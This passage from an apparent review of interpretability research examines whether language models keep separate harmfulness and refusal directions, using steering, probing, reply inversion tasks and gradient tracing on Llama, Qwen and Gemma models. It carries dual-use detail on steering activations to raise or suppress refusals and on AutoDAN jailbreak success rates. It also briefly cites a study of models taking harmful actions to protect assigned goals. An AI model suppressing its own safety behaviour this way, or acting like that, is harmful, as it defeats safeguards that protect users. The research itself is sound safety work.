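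### Three tests

The easiest test to pass is separation. The direction must give higher readings for harmful requests than for harmless ones, including requests not used to build it. Most directions in this literature pass this test. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took readings at the last instruction token of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that the averages for harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart.

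Separation between harmful and harmless prompts is weak evidence about refusal, though. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a linear probe can already distinguish the two in base models, which have had no training to refuse, so a model can evidently have this information without using it.

The disagreement test uses harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. A direction that carries perceived harm should give low readings for the first group and high readings for the second. If the reverse happens, the direction probably carries refusal. The test is not conclusive, because the model may have misjudged a request, and its perception of harm would then differ from the researcher's label.

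The causal test is to change the activations along the direction and check whether the model's judgement of the request changes too. A rise in refusals isn't enough evidence, because changing activations along a refusal direction can also produce it. The experimenter needs another way to elicit the judgement, ideally one in which a perception of harm and a tendency to refuse produce different words.

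Zhao and colleagues ran experiments of all three kinds on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. Their study is still the main evidence for a separate harmfulness direction, and later work mostly builds on its choice of token positions.

### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

The study began with the effect of the closing template tokens. Without them, Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. Llama 2 wrote a fake news article about a political candidate on request and, when asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, began a cheerful piece about how magicians do it. It refused both requests when the closing tokens were in place. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked what changes between the last instruction token and the decision position.

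The drop also gave the researchers harmful requests that the models answer. These are otherwise scarce, because the models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench when the full template is present. For the decision position, the researchers therefore added requests from Sorry-Bench, which has 44 classes of unsafe request, including some that models often answer. For the last instruction token, they could also use requests that a model answers only when the closing tokens are missing.

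The harmless requests that were refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", which refers to a trading strategy, and to discuss the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

To see where such cases fall, the researchers computed two average activations at each layer and position. One is the centre of the harmful requests that the model refuses, $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$, and the other is the centre of the harmless requests that it answers, $\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}$. A new activation $h$ gets the score

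$$s^{\,l}(h) = \cos\!\left(h,\ \mu^{\,l}_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(h,\ \mu^{\,l}_{\text{answered harmless}}\right)$$

A positive score means that the activation makes a smaller angle with the refused harmful centre than with the other centre. Suppose the refused harmful centre is (4, 3) and the other is (4, −3). The activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with the first and 0 with the second, so its score is 0.96. The score is −0.96 for (3, −4) and 0 for (5, 0), which lies at equal angles to the two centres. If the activation and both centres are scaled to length one, the score equals the dot product of the activation with the difference between the centres. This is the activation's projection onto that difference, multiplied by a constant, so the score is closely related to a harm reading.

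The centres confound harm with refusal just as the usual difference of means does. The test cases don't, and the two positions gave opposite results for them:

| Request | At the last instruction token | At the decision position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | nearer the refused harmful requests | nearer the answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | nearer the answered harmless requests | nearer the refused harmful requests |

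Requests group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's reply at the decision position. Zhao and colleagues also scored activations at the two tokens before the end of the request and at each template token after it, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both fell on the side matching their harmfulness in all three models.

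In the simplified model from the opening section, an activation contains a harm part $a$ and a refusal part $b$. If the two parts are perpendicular, with $a$ three units long and $b$ one unit long, then along the direction $a + b$, and up to a common scale, answered harmless requests lie at 0, refused harmless ones at 1, answered harmful ones at 9 and refused harmful ones at 10. The midpoint between the two centres is 5, so the awkward cases, refused harmless and answered harmful requests, fall on the side that matches their harm. If $b$ is three units long and $a$ only one, refused harmless requests lie at 9 and answered harmful ones at 1, so both fall on the side that matches the reply. We can therefore infer from the grouping which part is larger at a position, but not that the other part is absent. The last instruction token could contain a fair amount of refusal without changing the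 result.

### Doubts about the grouping

An activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so the activation at the last instruction token is the same whether or not the template's closing tokens follow. If Llama 3 refuses an AdvBench request with the full template but answers it without the closing tokens, the activation at that position is the same in both cases and so doesn't determine the reply by itself. But the model refuses that request in ordinary use, so it isn't surprising that the request's activation lies near those of other refused requests.

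Harmful requests that a model answers with its template intact are better evidence, and the results for these differ by model. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the same score classified 93.9% of these requests as harmful on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen 2, where random guessing would get about half. The table therefore shows only a tendency, since many harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen 2 answer look harmless at the last instruction token. The models may not have represented those requests as harmful, or the direction may not fit the kinds of harm that Sorry-Bench covers.

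Punctuation could also explain the grouping. The activation at the last instruction token depends partly on whether the user's text ends in a word, a full stop or a question mark, and collections of harmful and harmless prompts can differ in their endings. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests mainly from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca and XSTest. Both of their published examples of refused harmless requests end in a question mark. A direction that responded only to endings could group those requests with the other harmless prompts, and it would do so only at the last instruction token, as the comparison of positions found.

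Zhao and colleagues don't report a control for the effect of prompt endings, although one would be easy to run. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which studies directions that separate true statements from false ones, replaced the colon at the end of its prompts with a full stop and recomputed the directions. The two versions were very similar, especially in later layers, so the final token had little influence on those directions. The same swap would show how much of the harm grouping depends on endings. Researchers can also match the prompts from the start. Reblitz-Richardson builds a harm direction from pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help handling those funds honestly. Both end in a full stop. Matching removes only some of the surface differences, because the pairs still differ in words such as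 "embezzle".

Zhao and colleagues point out a further problem with the decision position. Requests there could still group by harm if the model had misjudged the awkward cases. By that point, Llama 3 may take the question about strangling options for one about violence and refuse it for that reason. The activation would then lie near those of the refused harmful requests because the model now perceives harm. Grouping cannot exclude this, because it doesn't measure the model's judgement independently of its reply.

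### Steering harmless requests

The researchers next computed two directions from their centres. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the difference between the refused and answered centres at the decision position. They took harmless requests that the model normally answers and added one of the directions, without rescaling it, to every token, at one layer at a time.

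On Llama 3, both directions turned answers into refusals. The harmfulness direction had its strongest effect at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests. With the refusal direction at layer 11, the model refused all of them. On Llama 2 and Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on the harm signal, but that the signal isn't always sufficient. This is plausible, since refusal might also depend on how likely the harm is or whether a safe answer exists. But the vector may also be too short to have its full effect in those two models, or it may capture only part of what they use to represent harm. Repeating the experiment with several multiples of the vector would help to show whether the signal is insufficient or the vector was too short.

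The low refusal rates on Llama 2 and Qwen 2 may understate how much the harmfulness direction changed their replies, because the researchers counted refusals by searching each reply for stock phrases. When Llama 3 was asked about leaving a job, it began with "I can't provide information" and then suggested talking to a career counsellor or a trusted mentor. The search counts this as a refusal. It would miss a reply that warned the user about dangers and then helped, which one might expect from a model that represents a request as somewhat harmful.

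For harmful requests, researchers can add a safety classifier, as Arditi and colleagues did. *Beyond a Single Direction* relies on one because checking for stock phrases proved less reliable for models that reason before answering. The classifier wouldn't help with harmless requests, because an answer about baking and a refusal to discuss baking are both safe. A person or another model would have to read the replies and judge whether they help.

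The model would refuse whether the harmfulness direction made the request look dangerous or was just another refusal direction, so even a perfect count of refusals can't distinguish these explanations. The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, about 0.1 on Llama 2, can't distinguish them either, because it measures only the angle between the directions.

### Asking the model about harm

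The researchers designed the reply inversion task to separate the two explanations. They put a request into a sentence that begins "User wants to", add a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model therefore judges the request instead of fulfilling or declining it.

In an example from the slides by Zhao and colleagues, a user wants to make a cake, and the model answers "No" without steering. If an experimenter adds a direction that makes the model represent the cake as dangerous, the answer should change to "Certainly", a word that normally opens a helpful reply. If the direction only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay "No". Both changes would lead to a refusal in an ordinary conversation, but they lead to opposite answers in this task.

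With a user who wants to make a bomb, the unsteered answer is "Certainly". Subtracting perceived harm should change it to "No", while subtracting the inclination to refuse should leave it alone. The results on Qwen 2 followed this pattern, as did those on Llama 3:

| Change to the activations | Harmless request (unsteered answer "No") | Harmful request (unsteered answer "Certainly") |
|---|---|---|
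| Harmfulness direction | added: moves to "Certainly" | subtracted: moves to "No" |
| Refusal direction, added | mostly stays "No" | moves to "No" |
| Refusal direction, subtracted | tends towards "Certainly" | stays "Certainly" |

(One sentence in the forum post by Zhao and colleagues gives the task's answers the wrong way round, as a reader noticed. The prompt itself, like the slides, has "Certainly" for harmful and "No" for harmless.)

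Cases where the answer stays "No" show little about the refusal direction, because it could be pushing towards "No" or having no effect. The cases where it changes the answer are more informative. Adding it turns the answer about the bomb to "No", and subtracting it tends to turn the answer about the cake to "Certainly". As judgements of harm these would be absurd, since the model would find bombs harmless when more inclined to refuse and cakes dangerous when less inclined. The answers make sense if the refusal direction mainly pushes the model towards negative words and away from affirmative ones, whatever the question. This also answers the worry about the decision position, because if the refusal direction carried a mistaken perception of harm, adding it should have produced "Certainly".

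The size of these shifts depends heavily on the layer and the kind of harm. The paper reports that, at the best layer, subtracting a direction averaged over many harm categories made Qwen 2 answer "No" for 52% of requests involving hate, harassment or violence.

### What the task rules out

Steering along the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", where a push towards refusal would have produced "No". This is strong evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things in Qwen 2 and Llama 3.

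A general push towards agreement is harder to rule out. In every version of the question that Zhao and colleagues describe, "Certainly" is the answer for a harmful request. They varied the wording, such as by asking whether the prompt encourages wrongdoing or conflicts with ethical standards, but they never swapped the two answers, so a direction that made the model say yes to everything would also pass this test.

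In the earlier steering experiment, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of ordinary requests, whereas a stronger tendency to agree should have made it help more readily. Together, the two experiments fit a change in perceived harm much better than a change in agreeableness. The argument is weaker for Qwen 2, where the direction caused far fewer refusals. Reversing the answers, or replacing them with the letters A and B in both orders, would show directly which explanation is right.

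The task doesn't show whether the direction carries a judgement of harm or only a topic, such as crime. If steering made a request about a cake resemble a text about crime, the model might well answer that the request could cause harm, and it might refuse the request in an ordinary conversation. Researchers could test this by building a direction from harmless texts about crime and checking whether it changes the answers as much as the harmfulness direction does. If the harmfulness direction still worked after they removed this topic direction from it, that would be much stronger evidence that it carries a judgement.

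Punctuation, however, becomes a less likely explanation. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with directions taken from different token positions, the direction from the last instruction token moved the answer towards "Certainly" most strongly, on both Qwen 2 and Llama 3. A direction that carried only the difference between a full stop and a question mark probably wouldn't make a model answer that baking is harmful. The direction may still contain a punctuation component, which would distort measurements taken along it but have little effect when the direction is added.

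The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but they added the refusal direction to the entire prompt, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect on Qwen 2 when they confined it to the request. The refusal direction was therefore also present at the position from which the model predicts its answer, so part of the contrast in the table may come from where the researchers added the vectors rather than from what the vectors represent.

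When both directions are applied only to the tokens before the question, the harmfulness direction changes the answer and the refusal direction does almost nothing. This comparison is fairer, though it no longer shows opposite effects. It also suggests that the harmfulness direction does more than raise the score of "Certainly" at the end of the prompt, because its effect can reach later tokens only through attention. This doesn't prove that the model uses the direction to form a judgement, because the steering work by Cheng and colleagues showed that an attention head can copy an added vector forward in a form that directly favours certain words.

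### Whether "No" counts as refusing

A reader commenting on the forum post objected to the study's use of the word "refusal". The refusal rate is the share of replies that contain phrases such as "Sorry" in the steering experiment, but the share that say "No" in the reply inversion task. Answering "No" to a question about harm is not a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The reader suggested that if adding the refusal direction mostly yields "No", the direction has failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

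Zhao, the first author, confirmed that the rate in this task is how often the model answers "No". He explained that the "refusal direction" is named for what it does, which may be shallower than what readers mean by refusal. He suggested that a model may learn during fine-tuning to refuse with certain words, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to produce those words, with the context determining which ones appear. He left open whether language models represent declining to answer as a concept or whether their refusals consist only of writing refusal words.

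The reader also asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes give an answer close to "No". This suggests that the forced choice hides some real refusals, because "No" is the only negative answer it allows.

The objection limits what the task can show about the refusal direction. An effect on the word "No" supports the claim that the direction promotes negative wording, but it doesn't show that the direction does nothing else, particularly since the same direction makes models decline ordinary requests in full sentences. Allowing a third answer, such as "I would rather not say", would let the model decline within the task and show whether adding the refusal direction makes it do so.

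Whether "No" counts as a refusal has little effect on the evidence about the harmfulness direction. The direction changes the answer to a question about harm, and that answer means the same thing in either case.

### Beyond three small models

Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues present their study as an existence proof and warn that the findings may not hold for larger models. In the reply inversion task, models of this size sometimes ignored the question about harm and responded to the original request, so the researchers chose a different wording for each model. This is reasonable, but the published wordings are ones that worked, and others might give weaker effects.

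*HARC* (2026) constructs harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and reports that the structure recurs across five model families. The separation between the positions is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to three models. However, this is evidence about how activations are arranged, and it does not show that any of the models uses the direction to judge harm.

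Reblitz-Richardson reran reply inversion on newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's replies and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Because adding any sufficiently large vector can change some of a model's answers, a stricter check compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. The Llama result failed this check. The harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them slightly in the wrong direction, towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

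This doesn't refute the result on Llama 3, because the model version, prompts and steering strength all differ. It shows that the outcome is sensitive to steering strength. Reblitz-Richardson attributes an earlier failure of the test to using the difference of means at its raw size, but Zhao and colleagues found an effect at that size.

In the original study, steering along the two directions had opposite effects on the model's answers. This makes it less likely that steering just damaged the model, since damage wouldn't normally produce opposite effects. A random direction of matched length would be a more direct control, and replications should include one. The evidence that requests group differently at the two positions is broader than the evidence that changing the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement, which is strongest for Qwen models.

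## What the perception of harm responds to

Steering along the harmfulness direction can change a model's judgement of a request, but it doesn't show which features of a request normally produce a high harm reading. A request for help killing a neighbour's dog contains an alarming word, concerns violence, describes a serious harm and implies that the user means to cause it. These features occur together in collections such as AdvBench, so a direction built from them could respond to any of the features. Researchers have tested the role of wording fairly well, but the evidence on kinds of harm is mixed, and there is little good evidence on severity or intent.

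### Alarming words and harmful requests

An experimenter can separate wording from harm by varying each independently. This two-by-two design needs four groups of requests, such as these:

| | With an alarming word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I kill my neighbour's dog? | What can I feed my neighbour's dog so that it never barks again? |
| Harmless | How do I kill the lights in my room? | How do I switch off the lights in my room? |

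Suppose the average harm readings are 9 and 8 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. The effect of harm is the difference between the row averages, 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. The effect of alarming words is the difference between the column averages, 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The usual contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca mostly compares the top left cell with the bottom right. That difference, 9 − 1 = 8, is the sum of the two effects, so it can't show how large each one is.

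The same design works for refusal rates, but if a model already refuses every harmful request, an alarming word cannot raise the rate. Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, studied small models in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* and reports that removing trigger words from harmful requests left both refusal and the harm reading essentially unchanged.

XSTest allows a similar comparison, because many of its harmless questions have harmful counterparts with the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, is paired with "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on these questions in four base models and tested the probes on types of question left out of the training data. The probes reached an AUC, the probability that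 a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, of 0.88 to 0.93. The best classifier that used only the text reached 0.73. The models therefore represent something about these questions that a simple analysis of their wording misses. These were base models, so a trained refusal can't explain the result.

The probes did worse on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes both toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of the errors may come from the labels, which OR-Bench took from automated moderation, but the probes evidently respond to the appearance of harm as well as to actual harm.

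*False Sense of Security* found that phrasing had a much stronger effect. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B with AdvBench and Alpaca prompts recognised only 21% of the edited AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, the figure rose to 96%. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

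The difference between these results probably comes from the probes' training data. Tsatsos's probes were trained on harmful and harmless questions that both contained alarming words, so those words didn't predict the label well. In AdvBench and Alpaca, wording is almost enough to predict the label, so a probe can fit the labels without learning anything subtler. A probe trained on such data could therefore be bad even if the model represents harm well.

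A classifier built from Zhao and colleagues' harm score correctly classified most of the harmless XSTest questions that the models had refused: 100% on Llama 2, 78.5% on Llama 3 and 91.6% on Qwen 2. The harmless examples used to build the score included other XSTest questions, which would have made alarming words less useful for telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Harm expressed without the usual words is harder to detect. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on four models' representations of social media posts. The self-harm posts the probes missed mostly used figurative language, discussed legal cases or news, or referred to popular culture. The language a prompt is written in also matters. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) applied probes trained on English prompts to other languages, and reports that harmfulness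 representations get worse in languages with fewer resources when the harmless prompts are hard to tell from harmful ones.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A direction that survives changes of wording might represent harm in general or one particular kind of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 subconcepts of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The subconcepts come from CatQA, a dataset that divides harmful questions into eleven categories with five subcategories each. For each subconcept, they used ten harmful questions, with ten Alpaca instructions as the harmless baseline. They recorded the attention outputs in Llama 3.1 8B before these were added to the residual stream, and trained a logistic probe at each layer. Each probe's weight vector is the direction for its subconcept. The probes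 averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data.

To see how many dimensions the 55 directions needed, the researchers put them into one matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length each accounts for. If the singular values are $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the effective rank is the smallest number $K$ of directions that together account for a chosen share $\tau$:

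$$\frac{s_1^2 + \cdots + s_K^2}{s_1^2 + \cdots + s_{55}^2} \ge \tau$$

For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a total squared length of 20. The direction (1, 0) accounts for 18 of it, or 90%, so the effective rank is 1 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 2 at $\tau = 0.95$. In Llama, a single direction accounted for at least 95% at every layer except the second-to-last, so the probes at those layers were nearly parallel. If the 55 vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them, every pair would need a cosine of about 0.95 to reach 95%.

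Either a general representation of harm or the choice of prompts would explain this. The harmless examples for every probe came from Alpaca, so any difference in style between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions would affect all 55 vectors. One of the subconcepts is tax planning, and its questions can't have much in common with questions about racial hate beyond being harmful or coming from CatQA. The probes were about equally accurate on all the subconcepts.

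The words that activated the probes also cast doubt on whether each probe detected a specific kind of harm. Shah and colleagues scored 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text used to test for toxic output, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The probes also gave high scores to "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's knives and to "illegal" in one about a documentary on Prohibition. When they grouped the probes' weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched CatQA's categories no better than chance. Each probe was based on only ten harmful questions, so the small differences between vectors may be mostly noise.

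Despite the low rank, Shah and colleagues found that information about harm wasn't confined to a single direction. After they removed each probe's direction from the activations, newly trained probes still averaged about 87% accuracy. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) ran a similar test in the residual stream and concluded that the harm signal was concentrated along the direction it had found. The two studies extracted their directions differently, which may explain the disagreement.

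### Steering the dominant direction

Shah and colleagues then steered Llama with the strongest direction, $v$, at five layers. They subtracted a multiple of it from each activation $x$ and rescaled the result to its original length:

$$x' = \|x\|\,\frac{x - \alpha v}{\|x - \alpha v\|}$$

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the model's replies to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The share of safe replies rose from 89% without steering to 100% at the best setting. Utility, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell slightly at the strongest settings. Ablating the direction had little effect. Safe replies rose from 89% to 91%, and MMLU accuracy went from 55% to 60%.

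Steering was less effective in Qwen 2, where it reduced harmful output but didn't eliminate it. Against AutoDAN, an automated method that keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until the model complies, steering cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama and left it at 100% in Qwen. Steering in Llama's residual stream, where most other studies measure harm, gave no consistent improvement.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. If it represented perceived harm, subtracting it should make a request for bomb-making instructions look harmless and the model more willing to answer, yet the replies became safer. The direction may instead represent harmful content in the text the model is writing, so that subtracting it keeps such content out. Or its sign may be reversed, since a singular vector multiplied by −1 is equally valid. Subtracting it would then add perceived harm and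 cause refusals. Llama Guard can't distinguish these cases because it would rate both a refusal and a harmless answer as safe. The experiment shows that a direction derived from the probes can reduce harmful output in one model, but it provides little evidence about how that model perceives requests.

### How a shared axis and distinct categories can both hold

Zhao and colleagues also used CatQA, but computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of its eleven main categories. The harmfulness directions differed more from one another than the refusal directions did. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the refusal direction for that category had an average cosine of 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

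This can be reconciled with a subspace of rank one, because a cosine of 0.6 still implies a large shared part. Suppose eleven directions have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine of 0.6. Their strongest common direction accounts for 7/11, or 64%, of the total squared length. The rest is spread evenly over ten other dimensions, so it takes ten directions in all to reach 95%. From the same eleven vectors, a researcher could fairly report either a dominant axis of harm or that harm has many dimensions. With a cosine of 0.89, the common direction would account for 90%.

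The differences between categories affect the model's judgement as well as the geometry. In the reply inversion task, Zhao and colleagues subtracted various harmfulness directions from requests involving hate, harassment or violence. Subtracting the category's own direction made Qwen 2 answer "No" to all of them, at the best layer. The direction for adult content worked equally well, but the one for political campaigning worked for only 32% of the requests. The average direction, as mentioned earlier, worked for 52%, so the model evidently uses more than what the categories share.

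Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the shared and specific parts directly. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each CatQA category, with each pair closely matched in topic and form. One pair asks for a plan to grow either cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. The difference of means at the last instruction token gave a vector $v_c$ for each category, and pairs pooled from all the categories gave a general harm vector $v_g$. Park and colleagues then removed the general part from each category's vector:

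$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

Here $\hat v_g$ is the general vector scaled to length one. If it is (1, 0), the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have residuals (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have no component along $\hat v_g$.

If a residual contained only a category's subject matter, adding it to a harmless request shouldn't make the model judge the request harmful. Park and colleagues tested this with reply inversion on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models, while several others had almost no effect. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points. The order of the categories by effect size was very similar across models.

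Hate and adult content were also the categories whose directions worked equally well in Zhao and colleagues' study. They may share a component, perhaps offensiveness, that the general vector captures poorly. But Park and colleagues scaled every residual by the length of the general vector before adding it, so their results don't show how much the residuals contribute in ordinary requests. They also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so the vectors may partly represent refusal.

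In another experiment, they added a residual at one layer and measured the activations' cosine with the general harm vector at later layers. Most residuals raised this cosine more than random directions did, even though all the residuals were perpendicular to the general vector at the layer where they were added. This suggests that later layers turn some category-specific information into the shared signal. A model could therefore detect fraud and hate from different cues and still represent both as harmful.

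A detector built from examples of only some kinds of harm may therefore miss others. When Zhao and colleagues tested their classifier on OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen 2 version detected 21.5% of the sexual texts. Adding a few examples from the same domain, such as 50 sexual texts, raised this to 94.1%. The Llama 2 version detected 82.3% without extra examples. Llama 2's directions for different categories of harm are more alike, which might help it generalise. However, on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Llama 2 version correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe messages, so it may detect more sexual texts because it flags more texts of every kind.

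### Severity and intent

A direction built from two groups of prompts, harmful and harmless, has no information about degrees of harm within the harmful group, so a request for help with murder won't necessarily score higher than one for help with shoplifting. A high score may only mean that a request resembles the examples used to build the direction. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, though these aren't obviously milder.

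An informal study posted on a forum ranked JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours by their projections in nine models, from 82 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model's ranking closely matched the consensus of the other eight, with an average AUC of 0.963. This could suggest that the models share a common scale of severity. However, the study compared the models only with each other, not with human ratings of severity, so any shared bias would also raise the score.

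The author's follow-up experiment suggested that the agreement came mainly from grammar. It used 20 sets of four texts: a harmful instruction, a neutral instruction, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. One set included "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the same request for a candle, and a version of each that stated facts instead. Whether a text was an instruction explained far more of the variation in the projections than whether it was harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the candle tutorial scored 0.957 and the bomb tutorial 0.944, and vanilla extract scored well above sarin gas. JailbreakBench's more severe behaviours tend to ask for tutorials and its milder ones for things like emails, so phrasing alone could produce much of the ranking.

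This is a good reason to reject the ranking as evidence that models grade severity, but they may still do so. The direction came from 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", so it was closer to a refusal direction than a harmfulness direction. The author then built another direction from the differences between harmful and neutral instructions, and grammar dominated that one too. But the author used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average difference before looking for the main direction. If the author did this, it would have removed what the harmful texts had in common.

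A better test would keep the wording nearly constant and vary only the outcome. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) provides suitable outcomes, ranging from a person waiting ten more minutes for an online service to the deaths of a hundred people, with the loss of a month's income and a life-threatening injury in between. The study builds a scale of harm from models' behaviour in comparisons between these outcomes. If harm readings of the same outcomes followed that scale after controlling for sentence form and topic, that would be evidence that the activations represent severity.

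Intent is also hard to isolate. Park and colleagues designed their pairs to differ in harmful intent, but the pairs usually differ in the act as well. Using a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund is a different act from filing one's own return. To test intent alone, a researcher could keep the question the same and change only the reason given for asking. For example, a user could ask which garden plants are poisonous to dogs and say either that they have a new puppy or that the neighbour's dog won't stop barking. If the reading were reliably higher for the reason that suggests harm across many such pairs, matched for tone and wording, the model would have to be using the user's intent.

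## How perceived harm becomes a refusal

A high harm reading at the end of a request leads to a refusal only if later parts of the model carry the signal to the decision position and turn it into words such as "I can't". Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, sketch this process in three stages. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and the remaining layers turn it into text. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had studied the refusal direction itself but left open what in a request makes the model write a high or low value there.

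### Working backwards from the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi used a gradient to study this. In Gemma 2 2B, they defined $R$ as the projection of the layer 15 activation at the decision position onto the refusal direction. The activations at layer 5 affect $R$ through the ten layers in between. The gradient $\nabla_x R$ with respect to a layer 5 activation $x$ gives the rate at which $R$ changes with each coordinate of $x$.

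The gradient is a list of 2,304 numbers, which means little to a human reader, so the researchers compared it with sparse autoencoder features. If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i$, its score is

$$\mathrm{RG}_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

Suppose the gradient at one token is (0.5, 2, −1). A feature with the direction (0, 1, 0) scores 2, so adding 0.1 of it would raise $R$ by about 0.2. A feature with the direction (0, 0, 1) scores −1, so adding it would lower $R$. The researchers summed each feature's scores over the prompt's tokens and looked up the features with the highest totals.

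For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", a request that Gemma answers, the feature with the most influence toward refusal was one for sexual content. Features for sexual violence and domination also ranked near the top. The most negative scores went to features such as those for social gestures and farewells, which would move Gemma away from refusing. The gradient gave high scores to features for death and infectious disease on a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and to features for scams and fakes on a question about getting a client to pay for a service.

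A gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, so the researchers also steered with the top features. They added one feature at a time to layer 5, only on the prompt tokens and usually at the highest strength the feature reaches in ordinary text. Gemma then refused; with the infectious disease feature, for example, it declined to describe the experiment because the user might create a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on $R$.

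The match between the added feature and the stated reason is weak evidence about what caused the refusal. As a reader of the post objected, models often seem to start refusing and then produce a justification. The added feature also stays on the prompt's tokens, where attention heads can pick it up while the model writes its explanation. The fact that adding the features made Gemma refuse is better evidence of the cause.

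The gradient shows how sensitive $R$ is to a feature, not how active the feature is. Gemma answered the hugging request, so its sexual content feature may have been almost inactive. The method therefore finds what Gemma would have to perceive in a request to refuse it. Multiplying a feature's score by its activity would estimate how much it contributed. The researchers chose the three prompts by hand for being close to the border between answering and refusing. They don't expect the method to yield interpretable features for requests further from the border, which presumably include most plainly harmful requests.

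In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) averaged the gradient over many borderline requests and found that a feature unrelated to harm, a layer 5 feature for imperative verbs, raises the refusal signal in the same Gemma model. Amplifying this feature made Gemma refuse harmful requests it had previously answered, far more often than amplifying random features did. It also made Gemma refuse about half of the harmless requests that resembled them. A classifier for harm was about equally accurate whatever the grammar of the request. The researchers found no sign that commands alone trigger refusals of everyday requests, so grammar seems to matter mainly when the model also perceives some harm. However, they searched specifically for features that vary with grammar, so their result doesn't show how important grammar is compared with harm.

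### Harm features that drive refusal features

When adding a harm feature makes a model refuse, the feature could be acting through separate refusal features, or it could itself be part of refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm features from refusal features and test the connection between them in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

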